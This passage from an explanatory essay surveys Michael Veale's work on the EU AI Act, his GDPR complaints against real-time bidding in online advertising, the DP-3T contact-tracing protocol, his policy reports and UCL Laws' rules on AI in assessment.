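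France could even have to drop a law that Edwards and Veale had praised in 2018. The law entitles people to an explanation of government decisions in which an algorithm played only a part, including, where appropriate, how much weight the algorithm gave each factor in their case. The Court of Justice had once rejected a similar argument against national tobacco rules, but it did so because the EU law in question expressly harmonised only "certain" aspects of packaging. The draft AI Act had no such wording. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the Act might deregulate more than it regulated, depending on how courts read its badly drafted text, but they acknowledged that it was unclear how far it would affect national rules about use.

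### What the adopted Act changed

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with several changes that address the paper's criticisms. Anyone can now complain to a market surveillance authority. When an organisation uses the output of most kinds of high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation, even if a human took part in the decision. This right closes much of the gap that Edwards and Veale had found in Article 22, at least for high-risk uses. Organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which the draft had mentioned only in a recital. The ban on social scoring now covers companies as well as public authorities.

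The final AI Act's ban on manipulation is broader than the draft's in one way and narrower in another. The paper had mocked the Commission's example of an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers work dangerously long hours, and had complained that few vendors would admit they intended to manipulate people. The final text also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever their makers intended, but it requires "significant" harm, where the draft required only harm.

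The final Act kept the core of the product-safety model. Most providers of high-risk systems still assess themselves, and CEN and CENELEC still write the standards. The GDPR obliges an authority to give a complainant a decision, but the Act does not. The Act lets member states set stricter rules to protect workers from their employers' use of AI. Outside employment, according to the preamble, countries still may not restrict AI systems unless the Act allows it, so laws like the French one remain in doubt.

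The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties on the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly because the standards weren't ready. Private standards bodies have therefore influenced the Act's timetable as well as its content. In late 2026 the high-risk rules, the main target of the 2021 paper, have little or no enforcement record.

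### Supply chains and general-purpose models

The 2021 paper also discussed who would be responsible for a text generator such as GPT-3, which customers could adapt to almost any purpose. The draft required chatbot providers to ensure people knew they were talking to a machine, but GPT-3 could also produce other kinds of text, such as tweets or fake laws. Veale examined this question further with Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). For example, a recruitment firm might rent a language model, add its own software and sell the result to employers. Each company controls one part and may know little about the others, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". In Veale's summary, responsibility is spread along the chain, and companies can exploit differences between countries' laws.

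His later papers look at particular links in the chain. With Robert Gorwa he studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, websites where people share AI models, moderate what users upload. With Noëlle Gaumann he found that some laws against selling essays to students are so broad that they may apply to services like ChatGPT, even if the provider neither knows nor intends that students will cheat. The adopted AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and to give information to the companies that build on them. Veale and João Pedro Quintais cover these duties in a chapter for a 2026 commentary on the Act.

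## Complaints, technical design and policy advice

In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, Veale, who already wrote about data protection law, began using it against the online advertising industry. He and Jim Killock, executive director of the Open Rights Group, complained about real-time bidding to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator. Johnny Ryan, who then worked for the browser company Brave, wrote the expert report supporting their complaint and filed the same complaint in Ireland on the same day. Brave had a commercial interest in the matter because its browser blocks the trackers that real-time bidding auctions depend on.

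### How the auctions work

Suppose someone opens an article about depression on a news site. While the page loads, software assembles a "bid request", which describes the advertising space and the person about to see it. According to the ICO's *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019), most bid requests include the user's location, device type and cookie identifiers. They can also carry labels from standard lists, such as "Mental Health" or "Substance Abuse". An exchange sends the request to many potential buyers, whose software may match the identifiers to profiles they already hold. The highest bidder's advert then appears. The whole process takes about a tenth of a second.

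The complaint focused on the fact that every company that receives a bid request gets the data in it, even though only one wins the advertising space. Killock and Veale argued that nobody could protect the data once it had gone out to so many companies. The complaint named Google and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body, because they wrote the two main sets of rules for what a bid request contains.

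Some in the industry told the ICO that the labels only described the web page, so that advertisers could avoid unsuitable pages. The ICO noted that the published documentation also mentioned targeting. In any case, a label about mental health reveals something about a reader when it is sent with her cookie identifier. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2018) accepted that the complaints raised some real concerns about transparency and security, but called many of their arguments "hyperbolic or misleading".

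### The ICO's response

The ICO agreed with much of the complaint in June 2019. It found that companies needed explicit consent to use sensitive data such as health information in these auctions, and that neither Google's system nor the IAB's obtained it properly. It also thought that contracts gave too little protection to data shared with so many companies. In a survey of 2,300 people that the ICO commissioned, 63% found it acceptable for adverts to fund free content. After an explanation of real-time bidding, the figure fell to 36%.

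The ICO nevertheless did not order anyone to stop. It planned another review in six months and said it was moving gradually because it was still learning about a complex market, the industry had begun some reforms of its own, and many smaller UK publishers were financially vulnerable. A sudden ban could have hurt news sites that had no part in designing the system.

In a January 2020 blog post, the ICO again relied mainly on cooperation with the industry, though it said formal action might be necessary. In *Response to the ICO's blog on regulating adtech*, the three complainants, Ryan, Killock and Veale, accused the ICO of failing to act. Veale said that when an industry profits from entrenched illegality, "engagement is not a suitable remedy". He blamed the ICO's habit of looking to its own timid precedents. His criticism was largely fair, because the ICO had written in 2019 that the problems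 would not be solved without intervention. According to the complainants, it had also told the industry by email that further changes to the consent system were unlikely to fix the security problems.

In May 2020 the ICO paused the investigation because of the pandemic. It said it did not want to put "undue pressure on any industry", according to the News Media Association's *ICO Pauses Adtech Investigation* (2020). That August it closed Killock and Veale's complaint, although it still intended to resume the wider investigation. It told them the outcome was that their complaint had "assisted and informed" the ICO's approach to real-time bidding.

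### The tribunal case

UK law lets people ask a tribunal to make the ICO deal with a complaint. Killock and Veale applied in October 2020, arguing that the ICO had not given them a meaningful outcome. It had never told them whether anyone had used their data unlawfully. The ICO's lawyers replied that the two had not made a personal complaint but had asked, on the public's behalf, for an investigation of an industry. They also argued that a tribunal should not second-guess how an expert regulator uses its limited resources.

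In *James Killock and Michael Veale v ICO* (2021), the Upper Tribunal rejected the first argument, holding that the complaint concerned the two men's own data despite their professional interest in the industry. But it refused to make an order. It held that it could correct procedural failures, such as leaving a complaint unanswered, but could not judge the merits of the outcome. Anyone who thought an outcome was unlawful had to go to the High Court.

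In the same judgment, the tribunal sided with a young man, known as EW, because the ICO had refused to investigate his complaint after treating a suggested three-month time limit in its own guidance as compulsory. The ruling therefore protects people whose complaints the ICO ignores, but offers little to those whose complaints it investigates and then closes without a decision.

The Open Rights Group objected in *Our Adtech challenge* that this favours companies. A company can challenge the merits of an ICO order in a tribunal, while a complainant who dislikes an outcome must use the more expensive High Court. The judges thought the High Court an adequate remedy and said they had seen no evidence that its fees made it ineffective. The group chose not to appeal, preferring to spend its money elsewhere.

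Although Veale lost the case, the group counted some of the judges' reasoning as a victory, particularly their finding that a tribunal can decide for itself whether the ICO has taken "appropriate" steps. The case is now a leading one on complaints to the ICO. In February 2025, in *Dr Michael Guy Smith v Information Commissioner*, the Upper Tribunal preferred its approach in Killock and Veale's case to a later High Court approach where the two differed.

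The original complaint probably made the ICO look harder at real-time bidding, but it did not make the ICO stop the practice. The best evidence of its influence is a letter of July 2019, quoted by the Upper Tribunal, in which the ICO told the complainants that their material had been "central to shaping" its plans. But the ICO also said that it had treated web tracking in advertising as a priority since early 2018, and Privacy International filed separate complaints about other companies two months after Killock and Veale. When the investigation resumed in January 2021, deputy commissioner Simon McDougall acknowledged in Wired-Gov's *Adtech investigation resumes* (2021) that companies still weren't getting the explicit consent they needed.

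### The legal paper and the Belgian case

Veale also made the argument in an academic paper with Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), which the *German Law Journal* published in 2022 after an earlier release online. The ICO had left companies a little room to rely on their own "legitimate interests" for less sensitive data, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that companies could rely only on prior consent. They doubted that websites and advertising companies could ever explain the auctions well enough to meet the GDPR's transparency rules. They also found that real-time bidding encourages insecure handling of data, and concluded that regulators had to intervene.

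Belgium's regulator cited the paper in a February 2022 decision on IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework, which many websites use for their consent pop-ups. The framework records a user's choices as a string of characters and passes them to advertising companies. The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and demanded a plan to bring the framework into line with the GDPR. Ryan was one of the complainants in Belgium. The case was part of a wider campaign in which the Open Rights Group and its partners had coordinated complaints in more than 20 jurisdictions.

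The dispute was largely about who was responsible. Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Organisations that decide together are joint controllers. If IAB Europe only wrote a technical standard, the duties would fall on the companies that used it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the string of characters can be personal data and that a body like IAB Europe can be a joint controller of the recorded preferences.

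The Market Court in Brussels applied that ruling in May 2025. It annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the fine and most of the reasoning, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). However, the court held that IAB Europe was not a joint controller for processing that takes place entirely within the auction protocol. That was a serious limit for the campaigners, who had wanted to hold the industry's coordinating bodies responsible for the auctions as well as the pop-ups.

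In January 2026 the same court annulled the regulator's approval of IAB Europe's plan. IAB Europe (2026) welcomed the judgment, which requires the regulator to take a new decision that reflects the organisation's narrower responsibility. The court also found that the regulator should have heard IAB Europe before approving the plan. Neither judgment declared real-time bidding lawful. The case had not ended the practice more than seven years after the first complaints, although the Open Rights Group had written in 2021 that the end of tracking seemed "nigh".

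It is hard to credit Veale with much of the Belgian result, because the regulator had its own inspectors and had begun its investigation before the paper came out. However, the regulator's citation shows that it found the paper useful, and the paper had put the legal objections in a form that officials could use. After the 2022 decision, Veale and Nouwens returned to the question in *Can the Transparency and Consent Framework Ever Authorise Real-Time Bidding*.

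Veale has also used the GDPR to ask companies for his own data. In 2018 his complaints about refusals by Facebook and Twitter led the Irish regulator to open inquiries into Facebook's "Hive" database and Twitter's link-shortening service. The following year he obtained and published Netflix's record of the choices he had made in *Bandersnatch*, an interactive film. The request attracted wide press coverage and showed that the right of access can work, at least for a persistent expert.

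### Contact tracing

In spring 2020 Veale joined a team designing a way for phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The protocol, Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T), had more than 30 authors, most of them computer scientists. Carmela Troncoso of the Swiss university EPFL led the work, and Reuben Binns was another author.

Suppose Alice sits near Ben on a train. Her phone broadcasts a random-looking code by Bluetooth and changes it every few minutes, which makes her hard to track. Ben's phone stores the codes it receives. If Alice tests positive, the health service authorises her phone to upload the secret keys that generated her recent codes. Ben's phone downloads those keys, recreates Alice's codes and checks them against its own list. If enough match, it warns him. The server distributes the keys but receives no record that Alice met Ben.

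In the central system that UK officials first preferred, Alice's phone would instead upload the codes it had received from other people's phones, and a server would work out whom to warn. Tests were scarce, so NHSX, the unit responsible for digital technology in the English health service, wanted people to be able to report symptoms without a test. A central server could look for suspicious patterns in those reports and withdraw false warnings. It would also give epidemiologists data on how the virus was spreading and let them adjust the calculation of risk. But it would create a large database of encounters, which a government might later use for something else.

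Apple and Google announced a shared Bluetooth system for contact tracing on 10 April 2020. It drew substantially on DP-3T, although other groups had published similar designs. The next day Veale warned part of the NHSX team that the new interface appeared incompatible with their plan. An app could use it to check whether a phone had been near anyone on a downloaded list, but could not get the codes the phone had received. Without the interface, an app would have trouble using Bluetooth while an iPhone was locked or running another app.

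NHSX maintained that its app would work and tested it on the Isle of Wight in May. On 18 June the government abandoned the centralised design and switched to Apple and Google's system. Officials said their app had detected about 75% of Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. The Apple and Google version detected nearly all phones, though it was worse at judging distance.

Veale had identified the main technical obstacle more than two months earlier, but there is little sign that his warning changed the decision. Apple controlled what iPhone apps could do and would not make an exception, Germany had already abandoned a central design, and the trial had produced a result that ministers couldn't ignore. Veale's larger contribution was co-writing the protocol with many others. It gave Apple and Google a published design that privacy experts had examined, when governments wanted an app within weeks.

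In a *Guardian* article that July, Veale argued that the main problem with Apple and Google's system was the companies' power, not privacy. They had decided what kind of app elected governments could run, and they did not need to collect anyone's data to do so, so a privacy-preserving design offered no protection against that kind of power.

### Commissioned reports and advisory roles

Veale's first commissioned work was the case studies for the Royal Society and British Academy's 2017 report on data governance. The academies recommended a new body to oversee how organisations use data, and the government later set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Veale's case studies were supporting material, so the recommendation cannot be attributed to him.

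He had a larger part in *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (2019), which the Law Society of England and Wales published after an inquiry by a commission of its own. The commission looked at tools such as facial recognition and software that scores a suspect's risk of reoffending. Its main recommendations were:

- a national register of the algorithmic systems that public bodies use
- a clear legal basis for each system, declared before anyone uses it
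- human management of every complex system, by public bodies that can explain how it reached a particular decision
- public ownership of software where possible, so that officials and not suppliers make the politically sensitive design choices

Such a register would have helped Veale find projects for his 2016 interviews. In 2021 the government introduced a standard form for public bodies to publish details of their algorithms. It made the form compulsory for central departments in 2024, but not for police forces, whose systems had been the Law Society's main concern. Several other organisations had also called for more transparency, so the report deserves only part of the credit.

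Veale co-wrote *Cybersecurity for Elections* (2020) for the Commonwealth Secretariat with Ian Brown, Christopher Marsden and James Lee. The guide contains advice for election officials on protecting the whole process, from the voter register to the announcement of results. Guides like this are hard to evaluate, because a country that avoids an attack may have followed the advice or may not have been a target.

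Veale sits on the advisory councils of the Open Rights Group and Foxglove. By 2021 he was also a member of the working group on data regulation at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. He has served on the ICO's technology advisory panel too, which is unusual for someone who took the ICO to a tribunal. These roles give him access to officials and campaigners, but there is rarely a public record of what advisers changed.

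The Council of Europe, the European Commission and the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty have cited Veale's academic work with Edwards on the right to an explanation.

### AI in legal education

In 2025, as Vice-Dean, Veale led a position paper with eight co-authors, *Artificial Intelligence, Education and Assessment at UCL Laws*. They proposed that at least half of a student's assessment should be "secure", meaning that the faculty can be confident that generative AI did not do the work. Supervised and oral exams can meet this standard, but essays written at home generally can't.

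The main reason was educational. Law students learn to build an argument by struggling with cases and drafts, and a student who hands that work to a chatbot may never acquire the skill. Another reason was that employers and the public should be able to trust a law degree. Policing unsupervised essays is a poor alternative because software meant to detect AI writing makes mistakes and can lead a university to accuse an honest student.

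By contrast, the Russell Group, which represents 24 research universities including UCL, said in its 2023 principles on generative AI that universities should adapt their teaching and assessment to include the ethical use of these tools. On this view, law firms already use AI, so a degree that tests students mainly without it prepares them for a job that is disappearing. Exams also reward speed and memory, which are only a small part of a lawyer's work.

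UCL Laws can answer some of these objections, since up to half of the assessment can still take other forms and an oral exam need not reward speed. It is harder to say which skills lawyers will still need to use without help. A graduate who checks a chatbot's legal argument has to know what a good one looks like, which supports the faculty's position for now. But the paper cannot show that half is the right proportion. To find out, the faculty would need to compare how its students perform under different mixes of assessment.
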